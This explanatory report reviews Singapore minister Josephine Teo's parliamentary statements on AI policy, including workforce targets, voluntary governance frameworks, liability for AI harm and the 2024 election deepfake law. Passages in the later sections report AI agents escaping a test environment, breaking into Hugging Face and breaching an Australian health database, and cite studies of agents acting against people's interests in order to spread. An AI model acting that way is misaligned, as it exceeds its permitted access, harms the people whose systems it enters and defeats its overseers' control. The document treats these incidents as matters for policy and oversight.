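# Josephine Teo's statements on AI in Singapore's Parliament

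## What Teo promised in the budget debates of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Josephine Teo is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, and she answers for the government when Members of Parliament (MPs) ask about artificial intelligence (AI). Her ministry, MDDI, was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 2024. It oversees the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media, telecoms and online safety and funds training for technology jobs. Singapore has no general AI law and Teo has declined to propose one, so her speeches contain much of what the government has promised to do about AI. She gives the main speeches every March, in the budget debate.

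### How the debates work

The Finance Minister presents the budget in February and MPs debate it as a whole. REACH, the government's public feedback unit, says Parliament then sits as a Committee of Supply (COS) to examine each ministry's plans. This stage usually starts in early March and lasts seven to ten days, according to *BT explains Singapore Budget 101*. Finally, Parliament votes on the Supply Bill, which authorises the spending.

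To speak in the committee debates on the budget, an MP moves a "cut", a motion to reduce the budget under debate by a token sum. Mothership (2022) reported that Tin Pei Ling opened the 2022 debates by moving to take S$100 off the budget of the Prime Minister's Office, then spoke about digital services. Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper Supplement* (2024) lists a string of cuts, also of S$100, each with a topic and an MP's name. The minister answers a batch of cuts in one speech, so Teo's budget speeches mix announcements with replies to a dozen named members. A time limit, the "guillotine", ends the debate whether or not MPs have finished.

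During the rest of the year MPs use parliamentary questions (PQs). An MP files a question, and the minister answers it aloud at a sitting or in writing. Written replies go out in the minister's name. For example, the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions* (2026), a collection by the main opposition party, lists a reply about the risks of a new AI model under "Mrs Josephine Teo". Oral answers are harder to attribute because Teo's junior ministers often speak for MDDI. Two of them, Tan Kiat How and Janil Puthucheary, gave their own speeches in the debate that MDDI's *COS 2024* (2024) covers. The ministry also publishes answers under the heading "MDDI's response", which does not identify the speaker, as MDDI (2025) did with an oral question on AI training. A statement by Tan commits the ministry as much as one by Teo does, but it is not evidence of what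 Teo herself chose to say.

### March 2024: practitioners, guardrails and data centres

By 1 March 2024, at least 15 MPs had raised AI in that year's debates. Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024*, agreed with one of them, Mariam Jaafar, that hype should not drive the country's ambitions. The government had funded its own language model, SEA-LION, partly to build skills and partly to test whether training on Southeast Asian languages had any value. It had otherwise "avoided headlong competition with builders of big frontier models", the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because those cost much more. She argued that Singapore would do better to find good uses for whichever model suited the job, wherever it was built.

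The position had not changed by May 2026, when Teo (2026), speaking outside Parliament in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, repeated that Singapore could not outspend the biggest spenders. SEA-LION has found a regional niche, with more than 60 deployments according to *NAIS update* (2026), a Singapore government progress report on the national AI strategy. But the choice has a drawback that became clearer later, since a country that buys its frontier AI from abroad has little direct control over how the makers build it.

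Teo divided people who work with AI into three groups: creators, who do research and design frontier systems; practitioners, such as data scientists and machine learning engineers, who apply AI within organisations; and users. For creators, she announced a visiting professorship, and by May 2026 nine foreign-based researchers were working with local academics under it. For practitioners, she said the government would triple their number to 15,000 over five years.

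Tripling in five years requires growth of about 24.6% a year. A year later, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2025*, Teo (2025) estimated that the pool had grown by "nearly 25%" from a base of under 5,000. Growth in the first year was therefore roughly on pace, and the pool stood at no more than roughly 6,250. This is consistent with an IMDA figure in *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025), from the government's Economic Development Board (EDB), which put the number of AI professionals at more than 6,000 in May 2025.

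That seems to be the latest public count, and it is now a year and a half old. At the pace Teo needs, the pool should have reached about 7,750 by March 2026. She gave no figure in that month's budget speech. The strategy update two months later reported "good momentum" towards 15,000 but also gave no count. *Singapore's tech workforce grows 4% as 2025 digital economy hits S$144.1 billion* (Young, 2026) reported that AI jobs were among the fastest-growing technology occupations, based on IMDA's yearly survey of the digital economy, published in October 2026. The technology workforce as a whole grew by 3.8% in 2025. AI roles could easily have grown six or seven times as fast, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they did.

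The later years are also harder, because compound growth requires about 1,200 extra practitioners in the first year and nearly 3,000 in the fifth. The government's best-known training route, the AI Apprenticeship Programme, had produced just over 400 practitioners since 2018, according to a written reply from MDDI (2026) to the opposition MP He Ting Ru. The training places that EDB described in 2025 came to about 800, half of them at companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Most of the other practitioners will have to come from universities, from employers who retrain their own staff, or from abroad. The government could more easily raise the total by counting more kinds of job as AI practice, since Teo gave examples of practitioners but no definition that would rule this out.

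Teo named cyberattacks, scams and misinformation as threats that AI can make worse. "Guardrails are therefore necessary," she said. Most of the guardrails she went on to describe are voluntary, including AI Verify and the Model AI Governance Framework. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, is a testing framework and software toolkit for checking AI systems. The Model AI Governance Framework, which dates from 2019, is guidance for organisations that use AI. In January 2024 the government proposed a version for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound.

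The data-protection guidelines that came out on the day of the speech are closer to the law. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote them to explain how the existing Personal Data Protection Act applies when an AI system uses personal data to make recommendations or decisions. They are advisory, so they interpret the Act without adding duties to it. Three MPs, Christopher de Souza, Xie Yao Quan and Mark Lee, had asked about safe AI and about protection for personal data that may be used to train AI models. The guidelines left a gap on generative AI, for which Teo said only that PDPC would "next consider giving guidance". She did not mention the subject in her 2025 or 2026 budget speech, and it is unclear whether the commission ever settled on such guidance.

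Her promise about data centres went much further. In 2023 a series of outages hit government services, banks and the websites of public hospitals. The worst for bank customers came that October, when a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted online banking for more than 12 hours and 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed. Cybersecurity rules do not deal with cooling failures, so Teo told MPs that a taskforce was studying a Digital Infrastructure Act to cover outages caused by fires, faulty configurations and similar problems, and was considering non-binding guidance to accompany it.

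The guidance came first, as IMDA guidelines for cloud services and data centres. In 2025 Teo said the ministry aimed to introduce the Act, and in February 2026 Tan Kiat How expected to table it later in the year, according to W.Media's *Singapore to impose PUE requirements on all data centers* (2026). A three-week consultation on a draft followed in July. The ministry introduced the Bill on 8 September, and Parliament passed it on 7 October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*), two years and seven months after the study.

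MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) explains whom it covers:

- Data centres that serve outside customers need a resilience licence if their computing equipment can draw 10 megawatts or more. So do cloud providers whose infrastructure and platform services earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years.
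- These licensees must manage security risks, keep plans for continuity and recovery, and report serious disruptions to IMDA.
- Every data centre of 3 megawatts or more needs a licence that carries energy-efficiency requirements. This part was not in Teo's 2024 outline.

The law covers the data centres and cloud services that AI runs on, but it does not make companies responsible for how their AI models behave. The ministry said it went beyond guidelines because risks had grown more complex and only a common legal baseline would give consistent results across the industry. Someone who wanted binding rules for AI systems could make nearly the same argument.

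### March 2025: jobs, and safety as a source of them

MPs had also worried about jobs in 2024, and Teo had answered then that workers who are good with AI would displace workers who are not. On 7 March 2025 she said that many jobs would still be around, and that the danger to "these jobs" came from more competitive countries and cities rather than from AI. Her solution was to make as many people and firms as possible more productive with AI.

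"These jobs" refers only to the jobs that survive. A few sentences later, Teo accepted that AI would replace some of the others while creating new ones. Her point about rivals is reasonable for a small trading economy, but it offers little to workers who lose their jobs, and it includes no estimate of how many will.

Her emphasis has shifted since, at least outside Parliament. In her May 2026 speech she called it a fact that some tasks may disappear, and listed the effect on jobs among her main concerns. That August she said that the government could not prevent AI from affecting jobs but could help people who were willing to adapt (quoted in Human Resources Online's *IMDA to open up 2,000 job and training opportunities in AI*). By October the Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, was voicing concern about young workers. He said in CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of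 career ladder* (2026) that AI would take over routine work, and that workers might lose what they learn from doing it.

These fears don't refute her, and the employment figures for technology work are still good. There were 222,200 technology workers in 2025, more than the year before, and Young reported that the median wage had risen slightly to S$8,000 a month. But figures for all technology workers reveal little about new graduates, the group Wong had in mind.

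In the more original part of the speech, Teo treated AI safety as an industry. She argued that companies adopting AI will want somebody to test it, much as the spread of office computing created work for IT auditors. She expected the testing market to be worth billions in time, but did not say how much of it Singapore might win. The month before, she had launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a project of the AI Verify Foundation to promote good practice in testing systems that use generative AI. The government set up the foundation as an open-source body around its toolkit, with members such as IBM, Google and the Singaporean bank DBS.

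In May 2026 Teo said that the government was launching a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, because companies that want a proper test ask whom they can trust to do it. The scheme addresses a real obstacle to the market she had described. But it does not require anyone to buy a test, whereas auditors, to whom she had compared testers, get much of their business from laws that require audits. She set no target for testing jobs, so there is no figure to check her forecast against.

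In the same speech, Teo promised a law to help victims of online harm and a code of practice for social media companies on fake content.

### March 2026: firms, "bilingual" workers and frontier models

A year later the plan's focus had moved from specialists to businesses and workers more broadly. On 2 March 2026, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, Teo (2026) warned that a few leading companies would pull away while smaller firms, which together employ most of the workforce, fell behind. In response, she set out a National AI Impact Programme that would help 10,000 local enterprises build AI into their business processes over three years. The government would also support 100,000 workers to become "AI Bilingual", meaning competent both in their own profession and in applying AI to it, starting with accountants and lawyers. The strategy update in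 May set the same three-year period for the workers' target.

AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms rose from 14.5% to 23.4%, according to the IMDA figures in Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). The strategy update gives 14.5% as the level for 2024, so the 23.4% almost certainly describes 2025, before the programme existed. Firms were therefore taking up AI quickly without it. When Teo told Parliament in March 2026 that 15% of small firms used AI "today", her figure was more than a year old and the true one was probably well above it. The test for the programme is whether firms get past simple uses, which the adoption rate doesn't measure. Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint* (2026) puts the number of firms that had received government support for generative AI at just over 1,200,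 with close to 300 projects committed by April 2026.

More than 105,000 people took AI-related courses with state support in 2025 alone, according to the Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026). If attending a course were enough to make a worker bilingual, Singapore would have met Teo's three-year target before she announced it. How ambitious the target is therefore depends on the standard workers must meet. Later in March, outside Parliament, Teo said that each profession would need a "minimum vocabulary" of AI knowledge, and compared it with the 5,000 or so words that someone needs for professional English. BritCham Singapore's *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme* reports those remarks. The employment and wage growth mentioned in its title are better measures than attendance because they are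 much harder to inflate.

Teo announced a version of the Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks and act on other software with little supervision. She said no other government had issued such guidelines. Under the framework, which is voluntary like the earlier versions, organisations should keep humans overseeing these systems.

Teo then devoted one sentence to the most powerful models, saying the government would "progressively strengthen safeguards" for "high-risk, high-impact systems like frontier models". This was her strongest statement about AI risk in the three speeches, but also her vaguest, because she did not say which safeguards, who would have to apply them, or by when.

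MPs had very little time to question the new commitment on frontier models. The session for follow-up questions after the ministry's speeches lasted about 25 minutes, and Teo and her Minister of State used roughly 19 of those minutes, according to The Online Citizen's *Josephine Teo touts state-funded media as bulwark against misinformation* (2026). Members from both sides still had their hands up when the Deputy Speaker allowed one last question. The time limit, called the guillotine, is an ordinary rule. Parliament of Singapore's *Glossary* explains that the House enforces it strictly in these debates to get through every ministry in a set number of days. Nobody recorded what the remaining members wanted to ask, and it may have had nothing to do with AI.

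The subject came up again within weeks. In May 2026 the opposition MP Louis Chua asked whether the government had access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and what it was doing about AI that can find and exploit weak points in critical infrastructure by itself. Teo's written answer referred him to a reply she had given in the House the day before. In a speech later that month, she described the exchange as one about the impact of Mythos and about securing Singapore's critical infrastructure. Securing infrastructure is useful protection for the possible targets of an attack, but it is not a safeguard on the model. In the same speech, she phrased her remarks about the companies that build such systems as requests: "we ask for responsibility", "we ask for transparency".

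### The case for cooperation, and its first awkward test

Teo had explained to Parliament in March why requests make sense for a government in Singapore's position. Only a handful of countries develop the most advanced models, and their cooperation on safety "is not deep", so action within Singapore is not enough. But Singapore can bring people together. In 2025 it had hosted the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting of researchers, officials and civil society groups that produced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research. Teo promised MPs a second meeting to update the consensus.

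Teo kept that promise within eleven weeks. Opening the main conference on 18 May 2026, she spoke of countries' dependence on foreign systems they cannot fully inspect. She said experts were now raising concerns about loss of control, with studies suggesting that AI agents may act against people's interests in order to spread. Small states cannot shape AI development individually, she said, but together they can influence norms and standards. She also welcomed offers to fund research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. Funding would go further than publishing a document, but she gave no amounts, and agreement on research priorities does not oblige companies to act on the findings.

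By September China had invited Singapore to take part in a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the invitation came up in Parliament. Teo replied that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on the Chinese proposal or on Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition. Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other partners, according to the summary in CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). She did not commit the government to joining or to staying out.

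## Why Teo has declined a general AI law, and what MPs asked for instead

At home, too, Teo has mostly preferred guidance to binding rules. She gave her fullest defence of this approach outside Parliament, at a technology conference in Singapore on 31 May 2024. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, Teo (2024) said that the government had no overarching AI law and "no immediate plans" for one, and explained why. The ministry's later replies in Parliament give much the same reasons, usually more briefly.

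### The argument from existing law

Teo's main reason was that existing laws deal with many of the harms people fear from AI. Ministers can order a correction to fake news however it was produced. Employers are responsible for biased hiring even if software picked the candidates. Where a law has a gap, she thought amending it was often more efficient than writing a new one. Her example was "sextortion", or threatening to distribute a victim's intimate images. The government made it a specific offence in the Penal Code and included deepfakes, since a fake image can cause much the same distress.

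These laws mostly apply once someone has done harm. Teo accepted that preventing harm through better design is a different and harder job, and she compared AI to the early motor car. When manufacturers first sold cars to the masses, nobody understood all the risks or knew which measures would reduce them. People had to work out safety measures such as seatbelts and speed limits. She wanted research and testing to come first in AI as well, so that any new law would be based on evidence.

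In a written reply to the MP Alex Yeo on 7 July 2026, MDDI (2026) said that guidelines for particular sectors, such as finance and healthcare, may not be compulsory at first but give regulators feedback for future policy. The ministry said it would act where existing measures were inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed", as it had with the 2024 law against election deepfakes.

The argument works well for deliberate misuse, because the law can punish the culprit. It also works for an employer who hands a decision to software and remains responsible for the result. But it assumes that "AI is merely a tool", as Yeong (2024) pointed out in *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*. None of Teo's examples involves a system that causes harm that both its maker and its user tried to prevent.

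One problem with the plan to learn from guidelines is that regulators will learn most from companies that follow the guidelines, and those are probably not the companies they need to worry about. The condition about a suitable response is sensible, since a badly designed law can be worse than none, but it also lets the government agree that a gap exists and leave it open indefinitely.

### From "still nascent" to "where necessary and effective"

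The government had turned down binding AI rules before Teo took over the ministry. When the opposition MP Leon Perera asked about them in March 2020, MCI (2020) answered that it had no immediate plans for new laws because AI was "still nascent". This reason was bound to stop applying as the technology matured.

In April 2023 He Ting Ru asked whether the government was reviewing its approach given the frameworks proposed in the European Union and China, and when any regulation might arrive (MCI, 2023). Janil Puthucheary, answering for the minister, pointed to voluntary tools, including the Model AI Governance Framework, which DBS and Microsoft had adopted, according to the transcript in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). Three months later Tin Pei Ling, from the governing party, asked about a new body to regulate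 AI, and MCI (2023) again began its reply by describing a "practical" approach.

In November 2023, Teo answered Louis Chua largely by listing the dates of earlier sittings at which the government had explained its position (MCI, 2023). She gave Yip Hon Weng more of an explanation in January 2024, writing in *Stronger Frameworks for Ethical Use of AI Technology* that the government could not take a "one-size-fits-all approach" to such a fast-moving technology, nor "anticipate every risk out there" (Teo, 2024). This is a fair objection to a long and detailed AI statute, but it applies at least as much to relying on laws that Parliament passed before the technology existed.

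In 2020, the reason for declining a general AI law was that AI was too new. By 2024, it was that existing laws were good enough for most purposes, a reason that could hold indefinitely.

In the 2026 update to the national AI strategy, the government went a little further and said it would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo quoted this line in his July question and asked what risk factors or thresholds would make regulation necessary. MDDI listed three factors: how an organisation deploys the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively.

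These factors are reasonable, but MDDI set no threshold for any of them. A hospital planning to use AI for triage could not tell from the reply whether a rule was coming. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and attaches duties to them. MDDI's own law on digital infrastructure sets a threshold in megawatts for the data centres it covers. Risk from AI is much harder to measure than electricity, but the ministry could name some high-risk uses without measuring anything.

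The July reply then became the standard answer. MDDI referred Cai Yinzhou to it in August, when he asked about compulsory rules for AI agents, and Cassandra Lee in September, when she asked about chatbots. Both MPs, like Yeo, belong to Teo's party, so the pressure for firmer rules does not come only from the opposition.

### Who pays when nobody was careless?

In May 2026, Cai asked whether the government was considering strict liability for harm caused by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce their answers partly by chance, so some risk remains even after a company takes every reasonable precaution.

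Strict liability means that someone who causes harm must pay for it even if they were careful. Suppose a clinic offers patients a chatbot for questions about medicines. The clinic tests it for months, adds warnings and checks a sample of its answers every day. The chatbot still wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together, and the patient ends up in hospital. Under strict liability, the patient would have to prove only that the answer caused the injury, and the clinic would have to pay.

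Under negligence law, the patient must also prove that the clinic failed to take reasonable care, and on these facts it did take care. Contract law may not help either. A patient who used a free chatbot may have no contract with the clinic, and a service contract often requires reasonable care rather than a correct answer. The patient could sue the company that built the model, but would have to prove that the company was careless, even though outsiders cannot inspect the system and the company may be abroad.

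MDDI (2026) agreed with Cai that "residual risks may persist despite reasonable safeguards". It cited laws on online crime and misinformation, which would not help this patient, and said that courts could apply tort and contract law "in appropriate cases". Courts can, but Cai had asked about cases in which those laws give no remedy.

Singapore's judges have had some trouble fitting contract law to software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Court of Appeal case, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. To decide whether the contracts should be undone for mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only follow its instructions. A language model's answers are much harder to trace to what its programmers knew. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and a legal guide from Chambers quotes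 his view that the law "must be adapted to the new world of algorithmic programmes".

There is a serious case against strict liability, because it would hold the clinic liable for an error it could not reasonably have prevented, and small organisations might give up useful tools. If the developer is abroad, the local user of the model is also easier to sue. The case for strict liability is that the clinic chose to use the chatbot and can insure against its mistakes, while the patient had no say. MDDI did not argue for either view. It promised to keep studying the issue and to consult on whether any "accountability gaps" exist, but gave no date.

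In August, Cai also asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy AI agents. MDDI (2026) answered with the general advice in its voluntary framework, which calls for clear oversight roles, human accountability, and controls that match the system's risk and autonomy. A court could well treat that advice as evidence of what a reasonable company does, which would give the framework some legal force without a vote in Parliament. But the ministry did not tell Cai that a court would do so, and companies will not know until a court decides a case on the question.

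### Human oversight and chatbot disclosures

In the same July question, Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. MDDI did not answer yes or no, but said that employers who use AI must still comply with the Workplace Fairness Act, which had yet to take effect. That Act deals with discrimination. An applicant rejected because a program misread a date on a CV has not been discriminated against, and may have no way to get a person to review the application.

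The government does have a practical concern about oversight. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* warns that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". Yeo was asking for much less than that. In May, MDDI (2026) had told the opposition MP Sylvia Lim that organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. The ministry and Yeo therefore seem to agree on what responsible organisations should do. They may disagree on whether the law should make other organisations do the same, but MDDI has not stated its view.

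Cassandra Lee asked for even less. IMDA had released guidelines in which it asked organisations to explain the capabilities, limits and safeguards of their generative AI chatbots. She asked whether the government would make basic disclosures compulsory in sensitive areas such as healthcare, services for children, and personal data. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the three factors from July.

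The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for these disclosures than for scams or biased hiring, because MDDI did not name any law that already requires them. MDDI referred to another reply, but it would have given a better answer by arguing either that users ignore such notices or that leaving them out does little harm.

### Mythos: duties for the targets, none for the makers

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos from general release because the model was so good at finding unknown weaknesses in software. MPs asked what the government would do about it. Tan Kiat How, the Senior Minister of State, replied on 5 May rather than Teo. *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* (Siew, 2026) reported his remarks that day, and MDDI (2026) later confirmed that he had given the reply.

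Tan told the House that the government had no access to Mythos and so could not test it. The government relied on other people's evaluations, threat intelligence and its relationships with AI companies (MDDI, 2026). He called the model part of "a continuum rather than a step change". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was easier to get, and he expected open-source models to catch up within months.

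The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote that day to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking. It expected them to review their defences, know which systems they ran, fix weaknesses faster, control their own use of AI, and use AI for defence. Siew noted that the agency set no timeline for meeting these expectations. However, CSA already had power under the Cybersecurity Act to direct the owners to act, and it was reviewing their obligations.

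Tan announced no duty for Anthropic, OpenAI or any other developer. Starting with the defenders is reasonable, because a rule that binds Anthropic would not stop an attacker who downloads an open model and runs it at home. Teo made the same point in social media posts on 2 October, when she also described developers' safeguards against misuse as important but insufficient (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*).

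But the incidents that followed involved a different kind of attacker. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. When the MP Lee Hui Ying asked in August about OpenAI models carrying out cyberattacks by themselves, the ministry referred her to Tan's reply of 5 May. In that reply, given before the OpenAI incident, Tan had said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish, and that it was "a matter of time".

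Then in September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June. OpenAI had discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities only weeks later. On 7 October the MP Alex Yam asked Tan whether AI developers had to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of such incidents.

Tan named no such requirement, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026). He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, but that it could not just wait for others to report that they were hacking it. Criminals won't report themselves, but Yam had asked about developers, which are known companies and may be the first to find out what their agents have done. Tan did say that the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting frameworks.

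On the day of Tan's answer, Parliament passed the digital infrastructure law, which uses cloud providers' revenue from users in Singapore to decide which of them must report disruptions. The government could use the same test for AI developers, so it would be hard to defend the gap by arguing that Singapore cannot bind foreign technology companies. The government would still have trouble punishing a company with no staff or assets in the country, but the biggest developers sell to Singaporean customers and would have those sales to lose.

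### The same answer on agents, a year apart

In October 2025, well before these incidents, opposition member Andre Low asked for the government's specific plan to regulate autonomous AI agents, and whether it would seek legal powers over both what AI does and what it generates. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", to which existing guidelines and regulations applied. The ministry said it was reviewing how to strengthen them and running trials, but did not say whether it wanted new powers.

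Tan used the same phrase about existing challenges on 7 October 2026. His sentence about reviewing the frameworks matches the one from 2025 except for an added "also". The journalist Elysia Tan (2026) quotes it in full in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Between the two statements, AI agents had broken into the systems of an American company and the Australian government.

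The government has taken some steps short of a general AI law. IMDA issued its voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. In her written reply the evening before Tan spoke, Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and that no government agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised agent. A week later, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) linked the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The financial regulator plans to consult on further guidance in 2027. These steps may be useful, but the review Low heard about in 2025 had produced no new legal duty a year later.

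Teo herself has sounded less sure than the official line suggests. At a technology event in July 2026, she said the risks of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If so, it is hard to be confident that they are mostly extensions of familiar risks.

Tin Pei Ling challenged the government's position more directly in a speech on 4 November, which CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026) summarises. She argued that people can no longer treat agents as machines that humans operate. Agents act on people's behalf, so others need to be able to identify them and hold someone accountable. She proposed a national registry where a bank or a shop could check who an agent represents and what it is allowed to do.

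Jasmin Lau, another Senior Minister of State at MDDI, supported the aim but did not commit to the registry. She said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a registry "may eventually be needed", according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Officials are meanwhile building a registry of the public sector's own agents and the officers responsible for them, so the government evidently finds such a list useful for itself. A national registry would be much harder to run, because agents cross borders and different companies build them to different standards. Waiting for common standards is therefore defensible here, though not for incident reports.

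### From road safety to aviation

On 17 September 2026, between the first reports of rogue agents and the October replies, Teo published a LinkedIn post that compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). Without such assurances, she argued, people would refuse to board and airlines would have stayed a tiny business. She expected AI to need "similar set-ups" eventually.

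This differs from her 2024 comparison with cars. Cars were on the road for decades before governments required seatbelts, which supports letting people use a technology while evidence is still being gathered. An airliner, however, needs a certificate before it can carry paying passengers. Teo also now credited regulation with making an industry possible, which is a better argument for an AI law than most that MPs had put to her.

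Teo did not propose a general AI law. She wrote in a post that the safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and needed more research and testing. Lee (2026) also reported the post in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. For now, she pointed to AI Verify, the governance frameworks and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks. None of these can keep an unsafe model off the market in the way that an aviation regulator can keep out an unsafe aircraft.

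Aviation also suggests that a small country can have a say over technology it imports. Singapore builds no airliners, yet in March 2019, after two crashes abroad, its regulator suspended all Boeing 737 MAX flights into and out of the country a day before the United States grounded the plane. AI models are harder to block because they don't have to pass through a physical entry point such as an airport, and nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. But a government could stop a company from selling access to a model, or require approval before a hospital or bank uses it.

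## The 2024 law against election deepfakes and its limits

Teo chose binding rules for one use of AI. On 15 October 2024, Parliament unanimously passed her Bill to ban deepfakes of election candidates. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered by AI, that shows someone saying or doing something they did not. The resulting law, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA, applies only during election periods.

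### Why Teo legislated here

In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) began with cases abroad. In January 2024, automated calls using a fake Joe Biden voice discouraged Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary. In Slovakia the year before, someone posted a fake recording of a politician discussing election rigging, just before the pre-election silence period. He had been leading in the polls but lost. Teo said nobody could be certain whether the recording had caused his defeat.

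In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP He Ting Ru (2024) told the House that political scientists generally thought the recording alone had not. She still supported the Bill, because the speculation after the recording's release showed how dangerous such fakes are where people already distrust institutions.

Teo also quoted research by Sumsub, a London technology company, which found that deepfake incidents had tripled in a year in India and risen more than fifteenfold in Indonesia. She gave no totals, so these increases don't show how common election deepfakes were. More persuasively, she played MPs a video in which she seemed to chat about a busy day at the office, until the figure on screen said it was a deepfake. One person had made it in an hour with easily accessible software.

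Singapore already had a law against online falsehoods, POFMA. Teo (2025) explained its weakness most clearly after the election, outside Parliament, in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*. She said that POFMA generally leaves a falsehood online beside a correction, which does not reach everyone who saw the original. The government also rarely knows what a candidate said in private, so it needed a way to hear from the candidate quickly.

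In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) argued on principle that Singapore should not let any group of voters, "no matter how small", vote based on a falsehood. She cited the 2021 attack on the US Capitol as evidence that false claims can lead to violence even if only a small part of society believes them.

Taken literally, that principle would justify a much wider law, because a lie in a text post can also mislead a small group of voters, and ELIONA does not cover it. Teo's reasons for limiting the law's scope were mostly practical.

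### What the law bans

Content is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It is online election advertising, meaning online material that people can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party's or candidate's chances. Nobody has to pay for it, so an ordinary social media post can count.
- Someone made or altered it digitally, with AI or with older methods such as Photoshop, dubbing and splicing.
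- It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

Small changes can be enough to misrepresent a candidate. One illustration in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) is a video that adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. In another, a candidate standing on a vacant plot promises to build public housing "on this land", and an altered video shows the candidate saying this at a temple.

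Realism is harder to pin down. Teo admitted that judging it is "not an exact science". Officials would look at how closely the content matched the candidate's features and mannerisms, whether the lighting or sound gave it away, and whether it used real places and events. Her answers to MPs settle some common cases and leave others open:

- A realistic fake speech is illegal even if it carries a label saying that AI made it. Teo rejected an exemption for labelled content because viewers may miss a label and people can remove it before reposting. A large warning that stayed on screen throughout might still save a video, if it meant that nobody could reasonably believe the speech was real.
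- A meme is legal if it is plainly unrealistic. But humour is no defence in itself, so a photorealistic joke that some voters would take for news could be illegal.
- A composite campaign poster, with candidates pasted in front of a local landmark, is probably legal because people can see that it is a composite. AI tools can now make the join invisible, and Teo listed realistic images of candidates at events that never happened among the banned content. A party that makes its posters too well could therefore have a problem.
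- A fake endorsement by a celebrity is legal under ELIONA if it shows only the celebrity. If it shows the celebrity shaking hands with a candidate who never met them, it can be illegal.
- An AI-made podcast in which two invented hosts discuss a candidate's past is also outside the ban, even if what they say is false. Adding a convincing clone of the candidate's voice could bring it within the ban.

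The ban applies whether the fake helps or harms a candidate. He Ting Ru had asked about "positive deepfakes", which she said had appeared in India's recent national election. Her example was a video that makes candidates appear to speak languages they do not know. In Singapore, which has four official languages, a candidate might want to use AI to deliver her own speech in Tamil. That would probably be illegal, since Teo said the law bans a realistic AI video of a candidate reading a speech even if a person wrote the words.

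### From a complaint to an order

A candidate who finds a fake files an online request with the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, and declares that the content is false. Officials then check whether someone has manipulated it. One of their tools, AlchemiX, compares a suspect recording with the speaker's real voice. If the complaint is valid, the Returning Officer can order the person who posted the content, the platform or an internet provider to remove it or block it in Singapore. Teo expected them to comply within hours of an order, but set no deadline for the Returning Officer to decide whether to issue one.

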